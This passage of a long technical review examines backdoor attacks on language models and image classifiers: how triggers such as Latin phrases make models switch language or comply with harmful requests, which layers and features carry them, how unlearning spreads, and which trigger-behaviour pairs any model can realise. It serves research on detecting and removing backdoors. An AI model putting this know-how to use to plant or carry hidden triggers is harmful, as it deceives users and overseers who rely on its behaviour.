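Khilar found that training had changed weights in the early layers so that they reacted unusually strongly to the trigger's tokens. But restoring those weights to their original values left attack success at 97%, so the response does not require those changes. Resetting all the weights in any four consecutive layers did not remove the behaviour either, but resetting roughly the first eight layers together did. The number needed was 7, 9 and 15 in three different models. The mechanism therefore seems to be early in the network, with several layers able to perform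 the same function.

In one model, the weights still reacted most strongly to a trigger token after later training had destroyed the backdoor. A network can apparently keep a trace of the trigger after losing the response. This is a single case, and all of Khilar's main experiments use small models and one behaviour.

### Two accounts of a language switch

Gaperon is a family of French and English language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors for research. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German. The same five researchers studied these backdoors in two papers and described the results in apparently opposite ways.

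In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran the model on an English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output when the real trigger was present. If this made the first word of a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing French texts with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry information about a text's language.

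For each model and language, they compared the ten strongest heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. Across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the index ranged from about 0.18 (three shared heads, 3/17) to about 0.43 (six shared heads, 6/14). The 8-billion model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average, far too few for chance to explain the overlap.

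Some of the same heads also responded to both the French and German triggers. In the head most involved in both tasks, a trigger produced output similar to that for ordinary text in the same language, with cosine similarities between 0.13 and 0.80. (A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.) Similarities between French and German outputs were closer to 0, so the same head can apparently represent either language, depending on its input.

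Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language components rather than new ones. Their test of whether those components are necessary supports this better for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made triggered German text much less predictable to the models, but it had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. They suggest this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it.

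Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers. They measured how strongly the model favoured a set of common French tokens over English ones. They destroyed the trigger in the input, restored one component at a time to its value under the intact trigger, and calculated

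recovery = (D_restored − D_destroyed) / (D_intact − D_destroyed) × 100%

where D is the French score minus the English score. If D is 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with it destroyed, a component that brings it back to 3.1 recovers 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

They describe three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect.
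2. The signal then stays in that position through the middle layers, where nothing seems to process it much further.
3. In the last layer, a block that works on each position separately turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this block alone recovers about 62%.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English text by the model's internal values. The classifiers identified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but in the middle layers, from about 17 to 26, they classified triggered prompts as English. Replacing the values at the last position with those from a run without the trigger still removed almost all of the effect, so the signal was present in these layers.

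That result is unavoidable in the last few layers, since the model computes the next word from that position alone. It is more informative in the middle layers, because later attention heads could have retrieved the information again from the trigger's other tokens but evidently did not.

Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence for their claim that the signal travels in a subspace "orthogonal" to the ordinary language direction. In layers 16 to 29, the differences between French and English sentences do not share one stable direction, so there is no definite direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiment does show that a classifier trained on ordinary text misses a signal that the model depends on.

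#### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears if the two papers describe different stages. Three of the shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues identify for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the signal is hidden. Their method also favours heads close to the output, because it selects heads by how much they raise the probability of a French word. A trigger could have its own detector and signal in the middle of the network and still act through the components the model normally uses to write French. Kulumba and colleagues themselves say that the last layer treats the triggered signal and ordinary French alike.

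The papers' findings do not fully agree. Apart from a large but unstable contribution from attention in layer 17, Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that helped when they restored it alone, which suggests that the heads in layers 27 and 30 contribute little. The papers removed the trigger in different ways and measured success differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. The failure of the French disabling test also makes it doubtful that those heads are essential.

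*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French output, even when changing it does not control the backdoor. Overlap near the output can therefore reflect the text being written rather than the mechanism that triggered it.

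On either account, the attacker's network from the thought experiment is largely missing. The model can already write French, so training only has to connect the phrase to an existing ability. A similar pattern appears for a different behaviour in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), where the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests. With the trigger added, a harmful request produced internal values close to those of harmless requests and far from those of the same request without it. The model may then simply be responding as it does to any harmless question. (Other words also activated these backdoors, so the signal isn't tied to one exact phrase.)

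### Removing one backdoor at a time

If several behaviours share components, removing one backdoor might damage others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this with eight behaviours:

- continuing in French or in German;
- describing a positive or a negative situation;
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- writing in capitals or in lower case.

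Each behaviour had its own trigger of three unusual words. The researchers planted the backdoors in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. The Gaperon models already had the two language switches, and the researchers added the other six behaviours.

To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on texts that contained its trigger but continued as the original text did. These examples work like cover samples. Control training on ordinary text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so if removing one backdoor also affected others, ordinary forgetting could not be the cause.

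The removals spread to other backdoors, but unevenly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French trigger, while removing the Bob trigger hardly affected the French one. The two fixed sentences were the most resistant and still worked almost every time after other kinds of behaviour were removed. In the Gaperon model of the same size, removing either language switch also removed the other, and removals spread somewhat between these older backdoors and the newly planted lower-case one.

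Bouger and colleagues point out that all eight triggers have the same form. A model might learn to ignore any string of three odd words, in which case the spread would not be evidence of shared responses. This can't be the full explanation, because the Bob and Alice triggers also have that form and kept working. The behaviour must matter too, perhaps because similar behaviours share components, or merely because a fixed sentence is easier to learn and so harder to dislodge.

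To look inside the models, they measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and every other main block on prompts containing a given trigger. The distance between two removals is the sum of the differences between their shifts:

distance = Σ |sᵢ − tᵢ|

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the shifts that the two removals cause in component i. Suppose a model had three components. If removing the French trigger shifted them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German trigger shifted them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the distance would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. A removal of the Bob trigger with shifts of 0, 0.1 and 0.4 would be at a distance of 0.9 from the French one.

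Removing one backdoor disabled another mainly when the shifts it caused were close to those caused by removing the other backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of shifts and the other backdoor's remaining attack success averaged 0.875 to 0.945 in the four Qwen and Llama models, and was 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

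Part of the correlation that Bouger and colleagues use to explain the spread is to be expected, because the measurements use prompts that contain the trigger in question. Two models that both ignore that trigger should process such prompts similarly, however each came to ignore it. Similar shifts could therefore result from the backdoor's failure as much as cause it.

### A switch shared by different behaviours

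Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for a common mechanism across separately trained models. For each of three backdoors, they gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most between the two models. The first backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it write a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to answer without a password. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

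They then suppressed each feature on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and amplified it on clean prompts to see whether the behaviour appeared without the trigger. The table gives results for three of the five features. The middle columns show the percentage reduction in attack success, and the last column shows how often clean prompts produced the attacker's behaviour.

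| Backdoor | Suppress F33881 | Suppress F25828 | Amplify F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 58 |
| Write a fixed sentence | 8 | 97 | 1 |
| Require a password | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse harmless requests | 44 | 100 | 1 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 79 | 81 | 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 96 | 0 | 89 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by editing weights | 42 | 5 | 10 |

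The last four backdoors were not used to choose the features. Amplifying F3459 produced wrong sentiment labels in one model and unsafe advice in another, so other weights in each model must determine which behaviour the feature leads to. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch into whatever mode the attacker has trained, much like the detector in the three-network system.

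However, no single feature works as that switch in every backdoor. Suppressing F33881 almost eliminated one of the sentiment backdoors but barely affected the fixed sentence, and suppressing F25828 had the reverse effect. The two sentiment backdoors produce the same behaviour, but the one planted by editing weights responded much less to the shared features, so the planting method also affects the mechanism. The password case depends partly on how the trigger is defined. Its trigger restores normal answers instead of starting harmful ones, so suppressing a feature on triggered prompts is the wrong test.

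The researchers also planted the backdoor for harmful requests in one model while preventing training from using the shared features. Attack success was 3%, compared with 95% under ordinary training. This is good evidence that the backdoor normally depends on those features, but the result did not hold for all models and behaviours. For the unsafe-advice backdoor in a smaller model, success fell only from 32% to 29%.

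The shared features did not reliably control one kind of backdoor. The researchers trained a model to associate the year 2027 with content related to Israel, and the association spread to unrelated questions that mentioned the year. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, reliably controlled this behaviour. The model seems to link this trigger directly to a subject, without going through the shared features.

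*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sharing by replacing the selective attention of single heads with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Doing this within certain critical layers reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2% across several kinds of trigger. The paper attributes this reduction to shared pathways. The effect is far more concentrated than in Gaperon, where no early head accounted for more than about 3%, so it is unlikely that all language-model backdoors have the same internal arrangement.

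### The missing comparison

Testing the separation claim requires keeping the trigger phrase the same and changing only the behaviour. None of these language-model studies does this, and no published study appears to do it and then compare the networks' internal workings.

| Study | What changes between backdoors |
|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | The phrase and the output language, together |
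| Kulumba and colleagues | Nothing, since they analyse one phrase with one behaviour |
| Khilar | The phrase, with one behaviour throughout |
| Bouger and colleagues | The phrase and the behaviour, together |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | The behaviour, along with the trigger, the planting method or both |

If two models differ in both trigger phrase and behaviour, either could explain a difference inside them. A cleaner experiment would plant the same phrase in two copies of one model, training one copy to switch to French and the other to agree with users' errors. If the detector is independent of the behaviour, the early layers of both copies should respond to the phrase similarly. Copying that signal from the French-switching model into the other should then make the second model agree with an error, even though the phrase is absent from its prompt. A failure would be harder to interpret,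 because two separately trained copies might represent the same phrase differently even if each had a detector independent of its behaviour.

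## When a trigger cannot support a behaviour

A model is a function, so it returns one output for each input. Some pairs of trigger and behaviour rule are therefore impossible, because they require two different outputs for the same picture. This constraint determines exactly which pairs at least one model could carry out.

### The existence condition

Let w(x) be the output the attacker wants for T(x). If x meets the activation condition, w(x) = c(y). If not, w(x) = y. Suppose each clean image has one correct label. A function f that gives every clean image its label and every triggered image its wanted output exists if and only if two conditions hold:

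- (i) whenever T(x) = T(x′) for two clean images x and x′, w(x) = w(x′);
- (ii) whenever T(x) is identical to a clean image z, w(x) is the label of z.

Both conditions are necessary. If (i) fails, f has to return two different outputs for the single picture T(x). If (ii) fails, f has to return both w(x) and a different label for z. Together they are also sufficient, because f can be a lookup table that lists each clean image with its label, each triggered image with its wanted output, and every other picture with any label. Condition (i) ensures that the table never lists the same picture with different outputs for two triggered images, and (ii) ensures this for a triggered image and a clean one.

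An example with three-pixel images shows what the conditions exclude. Each pixel is 0 or 1, the first pixel is the class, and the third pixel is 0 in every clean image. The clean images are therefore 000, 010, 100 and 110. The attacker chooses an output of 0 or 1 for the triggered version of each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outputs. One set repeats the original labels, and the other 15 describe backdoors.

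| Trigger | Triggered versions of 000, 010, 100, 110 | Sets of outputs that some f can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Set the third pixel to 1 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | All 16 |
| Set the third pixel to 1 and the first to 0 | 001, 011, 001, 011 | 4 |
| Set the middle pixel to 1 | 010, 010, 110, 110 | 1, the original labels |
| Flip the first pixel | 100, 110, 000, 010 | 1, the swapped labels |

The first trigger uses a pixel that is empty in all clean images. It produces four different pictures, none of them a clean image, so it can support every rule.

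The second trigger also overwrites the class. An all-to-one rule still works because every triggered image gets the same output. An all-to-all rule requires output 1 for the triggered version of 000 and output 0 for the triggered version of 100, but both are now 001, so no model of any size can implement it. The trigger also rules out the rule "output 0 if the middle pixel is 1, otherwise keep the label", even though it leaves the middle pixel alone, because images whose middle pixel is 0 must keep labels that the trigger has erased.

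The last two triggers turn clean images into other clean images. Setting the middle pixel never changes the class, so it can't support a backdoor. Flipping the first pixel always changes the class, so the only possible rule is all-to-all, and a classifier with no backdoor already follows it.

Both conditions hold for the bright corner pixel on handwritten digits. The corner is dark in all the original images, so no marked image is identical to a clean one. Darkening the corner again recovers the original, so no two images become identical when marked. Each of the nearly ten billion class-based rules can therefore be carried out by some function with this trigger. A patch that covered the whole picture would turn every digit into the same image, so it would allow only all-to-one rules.

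A patch of ordinary size can still cover something the rule depends on. Suppose the trigger is a surgical mask on a face, and the rule depends on a smile that is visible only in the mouth. Two photographs that differ only behind the mask would then need different outputs, which would violate (i).

### Triggers that resemble clean images

Condition (ii) generalises Nguyen and Tran's reason for avoiding rotations and other affine warps. If a rotated stop sign looks the same as an ordinary photograph labelled "stop", the rotation must not change the output.

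Whether this rules out rotation depends on which images count as clean. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Just Rotate it*, used rotation as the trigger and trained networks to classify rotated stop signs as signs for a speed limit of 20. They then repeated the training with every picture rotated by a random angle and its label unchanged. The attack success rates were:

| Random rotation in training | 15° trigger | 30° trigger | 45° trigger | 90° trigger |
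|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 73.1% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Up to 15° | 0% | 65.9% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| Up to 30° | 0% | 0% | 72.6% | 97.4% |
| Up to 45° | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

Each trigger failed once the training data included correctly labelled signs at its angle, as (ii) predicts. The random rotation also affected the attacker's images, which complicates the result. In a version where signs of all classes carried a 30° trigger, random rotation of up to 45° moved the angles at which the attack usually worked from 25–45° to 65–80°. Some of the attacker's images had probably been rotated beyond 45°, where no correctly labelled image contradicted them. The pattern was also less clear for faces, as a 45° trigger in one test still worked on 58.4% of them after random rotation of up to 45°.

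If triggered images resemble clean ones but are not identical to them, f exists, but a network may do worse on both kinds of image. Wu and colleagues also trained an object detector to label rotated bottles as people. When the trigger was a 15° rotation, the detector recognised 69.0% of upright bottles, down from 85.7%. With larger angles, it still recognised more than 85%. They think the detector had trouble telling a bottle rotated by 15° from an ordinary one.

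Two theoretical papers treat this resemblance as a matter of degree. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) analyse a trigger that adds the same pattern to every input in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They find that its success depends on the share of altered training data, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of clean data. For a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean examples become rare fastest. If clean data don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work. The unused third pixel is such a direction, so if pixels could take grey values, even a very faint grey there would mark the image.

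*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* likewise finds that, in one of its models, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. It also finds that the trigger's effect peaks at a finite strength, so moving further from the clean data doesn't always help. Both papers analyse two classes with a single target, so neither shows whether the best trigger changes with the rule.

### One output per input

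With a fixed trigger T, a trained model f gives only one output, f(T(x)), for each input x. The always-0 and next-digit rules agree only on marked 9s, so no single model can follow both. The same trigger can have different effects only in different models, so the attacker can no longer choose the behaviour once training ends.

An attacker who wants to choose the target at test time therefore needs a different triggered version of the picture for each target. *Marksman Backdoor* constructs them as

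T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

where g is the pattern its generator produces for target class c. If g produced the same pattern for two targets, one picture would need two labels. For the same reason, no picture made for one target can coincide with a picture made for another, even if the originals were different.

Distinct triggers make such a model possible but don't ensure that training will produce it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, gave each target class its own patch and altered 1% of the training images. The attack's success rate was 94.7% on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, 23.6% on German traffic signs, which have 43, and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

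The shrinking number of examples per target may explain much of this. One per cent of the images is about 50 per target on CIFAR-10, nine on the traffic signs and five on Tiny ImageNet. Success also depends on the attacker's access. When Huang and colleagues used *Marksman*'s triggers but altered only the training data, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.9%. The original attack, which trains the generator and the classifier together, reached 100% in several experiments.

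### What a model can represent and learn

The existence condition allows f to be any function, including a lookup table, but a real model may be unable to compute it. Consider a linear classifier for the three-pixel images. It multiplies the pixels by weights a, b and d, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. With the trigger that sets the third pixel to 1, an all-to-all rule requires:

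- 0 ≤ θ, so that 000 gives 0;
- a > θ, so that 100 gives 1;
- d > θ, so that 001 gives 1;
- a + d ≤ θ, so that 101 gives 0.

The second and third requirements make a + d greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, a + d is also greater than θ, which contradicts the fourth requirement. The linear classifier can, however, implement an all-to-one rule with target 1, for example with a = 1, b = 0, d = 1 and θ = 0.5. Of the 16 sets of outputs, it can produce seven: the original labels, the two all-to-one rules, and four rules that depend on the middle pixel. A network with a hidden layer can produce all 16.

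*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives a general theorem about such limits. It defines the memorization capacity of a family of models as, roughly, the number of sets of irrelevant inputs the family can memorise on top of a correct classifier. A backdoor attack exists if and only if this capacity is above zero for sets of triggered images. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the theorem and adds that a capacity of at least k allows k simultaneous attacks with k different triggers. But the theorem establishes only that some backdoor exists, and the linear classifier can represent an all-to-one backdoor but not the all-to-all one.

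Even when a network can represent a rule, it may learn the rule poorly. Ma and colleagues repeated their rain-dependent attack on traffic signs with a shallower network. Attack success fell from 99.2% to 92.8%, and wrong responses to triggered signs without rain rose from 0.6% to 4.2%. They think this happened because the shallower network was less able to learn what rain looks like.

The weak results of Ma and colleagues' age-dependent rule for photographs of skin also came largely from poor learning. If the skin of a younger and an older patient looked identical, (i) would make the rule impossible for that pair. But the attack improved when they also trained the network to predict age, so the photographs contained information about age that the first network hadn't used. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 91.3% and 91.6%, so the difficulty was specific to the backdoor.

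### Collateral damage

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, use the term "collateral damage" for a source-specific backdoor's effect on other classes. It is the share of triggered images assigned to the target class among those from classes that are neither source nor target. On CIFAR-10 they trained ten networks with each trigger, using one source class, one target class and no deliberate cover samples:

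| Trigger | Attack success | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 90.5% | 58.4% |
| Opaque patch | 92.2% | 54.3% |
| Patch blended at a weight of 0.2 | 90.5% | 41.8% |
| Single pixel | 93.0% | 36.4% |
| Input-aware | 87.0% | 26.0% |
| Warp | 91.0% | 3.6% |
| Fewer colour levels | 100.0% | 2.5% |

The success rates are fairly close, but collateral damage ranges from 2.5% to 58.4%. The trigger isn't the only possible cause, because the share of altered training images varied from 0.1% to 5% and the last three triggers were tested on a different network architecture. The amount of altered data can have a large effect. In the rain experiment by Ma and colleagues, wrong responses fell from 21.5% to 1.1% when the altered share, including cover samples, rose from 1% to 12%. The warp's standard training also adds correctly labelled images with similar warps, which may discourage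 unwanted responses.

Yang and colleagues' tests on the German traffic signs, with seven source classes, allow a fairer comparison. They tested three of the triggers with the same architecture and the same share of altered images. Attack success was above 93% for all three, but collateral damage was 98.8% for the opaque patch, 85.8% for the single pixel and 10.9% for the blended patch. This is good evidence that the trigger affects how well a network keeps to a source-specific rule. The ranking may not hold for other images, since collateral damage on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet was between 82.8% and 91.2% for all four triggers tested.

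*T-Backdoor* found a smaller difference with data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness as timed pulses. Its three triggers alter the timing or rate of the pulses, and the rule used the same three source classes for each trigger. The rates of wrong responses were 26.8%, 28.0% and 41.3%, and attack success ranged from 79.0% to 83.7%.

Cover samples reduced the damage more for some triggers than for others. On CIFAR-10, adding as many cover samples as mislabelled images cut the damage from 36.4% to 4.3% for the single pixel, but only from 54.3% to 24.6% for the opaque patch. With three times as many cover samples, the damage from the patch was still 11.8%, and its attack success had fallen from 92.2% to 88.9%. The same rule is harder to teach precisely with some triggers than with others, which is evidence that triggers do not perform equally well, but not evidence against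 realisability.

### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

Some triggers affect even a network that has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues call a trigger positive if it moves such a network's output towards the attacker's target, negative if it moves the output away, and neutral if it has no effect. Most common triggers are neutral. A chequered patch in the corner of an image doesn't make a network with no backdoor classify a dog as a cat. The category depends on the target as well as the trigger, so a pattern that is positive for "dog" might be negative for "cat".

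To create positive and negative triggers, they repeatedly made small changes to an image's pixels that lowered or raised an honest network's loss for the target label. They then tested all three kinds in an all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training images. The table shows how often triggered images got the target label:

| Trigger | Honest network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
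| Positive | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| Neutral (patch) | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Negative | 0.00% | 0.01% |

The negative trigger failed almost completely, although nothing suggests that it violates the existence condition. Huang and colleagues explain that it carries information that pushes the image away from the target, which works against the label the network is supposed to learn. The trigger may also have failed because an image can become less like the target in many ways, so the changes might not share a pattern the network could learn.

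This suggests that the choice of target isn't always independent of the trigger. But the comparison covers only one target class, and the positive and negative triggers were calculated for that target. A direct test would train networks to link the same pattern to different classes, including some for which it is positive and others for which it is negative.

### Keeping the correct labels

An attacker who keeps the correct labels on altered images can teach the network fewer rules. A 3 that carries the trigger and keeps the label 3 teaches the network only that the trigger makes no difference to 3s. If the attacker marked digits of every class with the same pixel and kept all the labels, every altered image would be a cover sample.

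Clean-label attacks therefore usually mark only images of the target class, to create what *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes as a strong correlation between the trigger and that class. This suits an all-to-one rule, but it can't link one trigger to several targets. *FFCBA* (2025) leaves the labels unchanged and makes every class available as a target by giving each its own trigger. To make such a model output the next digit, the attacker would have to look at each digit and pick the trigger for the class after it, so the alteration would depend on y.

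Even a backdoor with a single target is harder to train when the altered examples have correct labels. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, point out that the content of these examples already fits their labels. If a network already classifies a marked 0 as 0 with confidence, the loss is small, and training does little to make the output depend on the pixel. A marked 3 with the label 0 keeps the loss high until the network uses the pixel. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an all-to-one attack with correct labels reached 88.5% on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, even with a large share of altered images.

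The method of planting the backdoor can further restrict which behaviours a trigger supports. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an earlier method, HTBA, that alters images of the target class until their internal features resemble those of triggered images from one other class. Because HTBA matches only one pair of classes, it supports only one-to-one attacks. The trigger in *Narcissus* supports all-to-one attacks, although both methods use correctly labelled images.

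Some triggers also work much better than others when the altered images keep their correct labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the correct labels in their attack with a separate trigger for each target, the success rate of patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.7% to 10.8%, even though they altered ten times as many images. The success rate of positive triggers fell only from 98.5% to 92.2%. Positive triggers had a smaller advantage on the traffic signs, where their success rate fell from 85.5% to 39.8% and patches hardly ever worked with correct labels. Much of the success of positive triggers may not come from the backdoor, since in the all-to-one test they already fooled a clean CIFAR-10 network about three quarters of the time.

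## Cases where trigger and behaviour are hard to tell apart

The separation claim assumes that an attack can be divided into an alteration T and a rule for responding to it. This division is clear for a bright pixel and the always-0 rule, but less clear when a trigger works on only one picture, when the model learns something other than what the attacker applied, or when the backdoor needs two features at once.

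### Triggers that work on only one image

In the input-aware attack, a generator g makes a different trigger pattern for each picture. One of Nguyen and Tran's two requirements for a strict attack of this kind is diversity, which means the patterns must differ enough from picture to picture. This requirement concerns only g, so someone could check it without seeing the classifier.

The other requirement is nonreusability. Let B(x, g(x′)) be the picture x with the pattern that the generator made for a different picture x′. The model f has to ignore this mismatched pattern:

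f(B(x, g(x′))) = y for every two different pictures x and x′

This condition applies to the classifier's outputs, so the generator alone cannot meet it. Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier to meet it by adding mismatched patterns to about a tenth of the training pictures and keeping their true labels. They measured cross-trigger accuracy, the share of mismatched test pictures that the model classifies correctly. This accuracy was 88.16% on CIFAR-10, 95.25% on digits and 96.80% on German traffic signs, between 2.5 and 6.5 points below the accuracy on clean pictures. The figures were similar under the next-class rule, from 89.40% to 94.34%.

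Nguyen and Tran tried training on CIFAR-10 without mismatched pictures, which carry triggers generated for other pictures. Clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, but accuracy on mismatched test pictures (cross-trigger accuracy) fell to around 10%. A tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class, so accuracy would be about 10% if the model gave nearly every mismatched picture the target label. The training still rewarded diverse triggers, so diversity alone doesn't ensure that each trigger works only on its own picture.

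Nonreusability still needs some diversity in the patterns g makes. If g made the same pattern for x and x′, the mismatched picture B(x, g(x′)) would be identical to the triggered picture T(x), and the model would have to give the same picture both the true label and the attacker's. Nguyen and Tran produced this conflict by keeping the mismatched pictures and dropping the reward for diversity. The classifier failed to learn even the ordinary task, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

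Nonreusability is arguably part of the trigger. T(x) = B(x, g(x)) is a single function, and a mismatched picture is generally neither clean nor an output of T. The behaviour rule covers only clean and triggered pictures, so it does not apply to mismatched ones. On this view, the cross-trigger test measures how precisely the model has learned to recognise T.

One can argue that it is behaviour by considering a single pattern, such as the one that g makes for a particular photograph of a ship. Anyone could paste this pattern onto any picture, as with an ordinary patch, but the model should respond only when it is on the ship photograph. This amounts to an activation condition that only one picture meets. A strict input-aware attack is then a very large collection of ordinary patches, each of which works on one picture.

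Both descriptions fit the same model. The second better explains the experiment without mismatched pictures, in which a typical pattern went from working on one picture to working on nearly all of them. The comparison is imperfect because the generator trains together with the classifier, so its patterns may have changed too.

#### Borrowed noise from an encoder

Li and colleagues define "sample-specific" only by the trigger. The noise that their encoder adds has to differ from picture to picture, but nothing in the definition prevents one picture's noise from working on another. They tested this by taking the noise from one test picture and adding it to a different one. The table shows how often the network gave the target label:

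| Noise added to the picture | ImageNet | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 99.5% | 100% |
| Another picture's | 23.3% | 98.1% |

Both attacks satisfy the definition, yet the noise was almost fully reusable on faces and mostly failed on ImageNet, although its 23.3% success rate there was still far above the 0.0% for a network without a backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for the learned trigger to carry over from one to another. They had also aligned and cropped the faces, which would make the pictures more alike.

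The miniature encoder that hides three bits in a picture's left column shows how resemblance between pictures could matter. It makes a pixel odd for a 1 and even for a 0. To hide 101 in a column of 0, 0, 0, it adds 1, 0, 1. Adding the same numbers to a column of 4, 4, 4 gives 5, 4, 5, which also encodes 101, but adding them to 7, 7, 7 gives 8, 7, 8, which encodes 010. A change made for one picture therefore works on another only if each pair of corresponding pixels in their left columns is both odd or both even.

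On ImageNet, the noise that the encoder T added to one picture often failed on another, but T itself worked on almost any image. When Li and colleagues ran T on 1,000 images of pure random noise, the ImageNet network gave all of them the target label. Whether this trigger looks specific to a picture therefore depends on whether "the trigger" means the encoder or the noise it adds.

### The warp applied and the warp learned

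In the WaNet paper, Nguyen and Tran found that a network can give the target label to nearly every warped picture without having learned the warp. They first trained networks on clean pictures and pictures with the attacker's warp, and both clean accuracy and attack success were high. They then ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign any picture to a given class.

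For the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", the patch was large and shaped somewhat like an airplane for a network without a backdoor, but only a few scattered points for the warping network. Nguyen and Tran conclude that the warping network had memorised pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. They found similarly sparse patches for digits and German traffic signs, and when they changed the target class.

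The paper doesn't identify the artefacts, but a likely candidate is the slight blur from averaging neighbouring pixels. In the training data, this blur would appear mainly in pictures with the attacker's label, so a network that detected it could fit the labels without recognising the shape of the warp. The scattered points are good evidence that something other than a warp could activate the backdoor, but less direct evidence of what the network used when it processed warped pictures.

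Nguyen and Tran's remedy is a third kind of training example, which they call noise mode. They warp some pictures with other fields and keep the true labels. These pictures contain resampling artefacts too, so the artefacts no longer predict the attacker's label. After this training, the patches that Neural Cleanse found looked much like those for a network without a backdoor. The networks also classified pictures with other warps nearly as well as clean ones:

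| Images | Clean pictures | Pictures with other warps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.52% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 93.55% |
| German signs | 98.97% | 98.01% |
| Faces | 78.99% | 76.74% |

The networks may have learned the warp less exactly than these results suggest. In the paper's formula, each of the other fields is the attacker's field plus a separate random offset at every pixel, which makes it rougher than the original. A network could therefore pass the test by responding to any smooth warp. Testing each network on other smooth fields would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

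T is the same warp with or without noise mode, the behaviour rule is the same, and clean accuracy and attack success are similar. However, the feature that activates the backdoor differs between the networks, so one could call this a difference in the trigger. One could also call it a difference in behaviour, because the attacker alters the images in the same way and only the model's outputs on certain pictures differ.

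It is clearer to distinguish the applied trigger, which is the function T, from the learned trigger, which is whatever property of a picture makes the network give the attacker's output. The training examples only partly determine the learned trigger.

This complicates experiments that change the behaviour but keep the trigger, because they fix only the trigger applied to the inputs, not the one the network learns. For example, two networks were trained on warped digits, and only their target labels differed. The network trained to output the next digit was worse at ignoring other warps than the one trained to output a single target digit for all warped inputs, so the two seem to have learned somewhat different triggers.

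### Patterns the attacker never used

Abad and colleagues looked for "alternative triggers", which are other patterns that activate an existing backdoor. Like Karayalçin and colleagues, they averaged the trigger's effect on a network's internal values to get a "backdoor direction", here using the values just before the final layer. For each clean picture, they then searched for a small change that would raise the target class's score and move the internal values along this direction. No colour value could change by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

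The search succeeded on most pictures. These are the results for one network design on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger used in training | Success of that trigger | Success of alternative patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Warp | 60.3% | 100.0% |
| Input-aware | 88.3% | 92.4% |

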